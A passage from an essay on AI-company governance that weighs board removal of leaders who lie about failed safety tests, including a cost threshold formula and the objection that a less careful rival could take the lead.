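The triggers above are meant to reverse this incentive. Lying about a failed safety test starts a vote, but the failure alone does not, so the safest choice for an honest leader is to report it immediately. Independent evaluators and protected employees also make lies more likely to be caught. This should work fairly well for written records but less well for conversations, and a clever leader might encourage subordinates not to investigate problems at all. An unusual lack of bad news from a company testing powerful models should itself make overseers suspicious.

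### A less careful rival

Removing a leader takes time, and a less cautious competitor might use that time to get ahead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making a related argument about slowing down, that the rest of the industry would have to do the same.

In the formula, this objection mainly raises *C*. If losing a good leader would also hand the lead to a reckless rival, *C* might be 5 instead of 2. Even with no risk of reversal, the overseers would then need at least a 33% chance that the leader is unsafe, so removal at 30% would be a mistake. They should take the objection seriously but also ask how long the disruption would last. A few weeks under a prepared deputy would rarely decide such a race, but a mass resignation could.

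A leader can also use this argument to justify almost any risk, since there is nearly always a competitor to point to. If the leader is unsafe, the company may itself be less careful than its competitors. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that it still stands by this promise. A board that takes the promise seriously would have to ask which competitor is likely to overtake the company, and how careful that competitor is, before treating a lost lead as a reason to keep a leader it does not trust.
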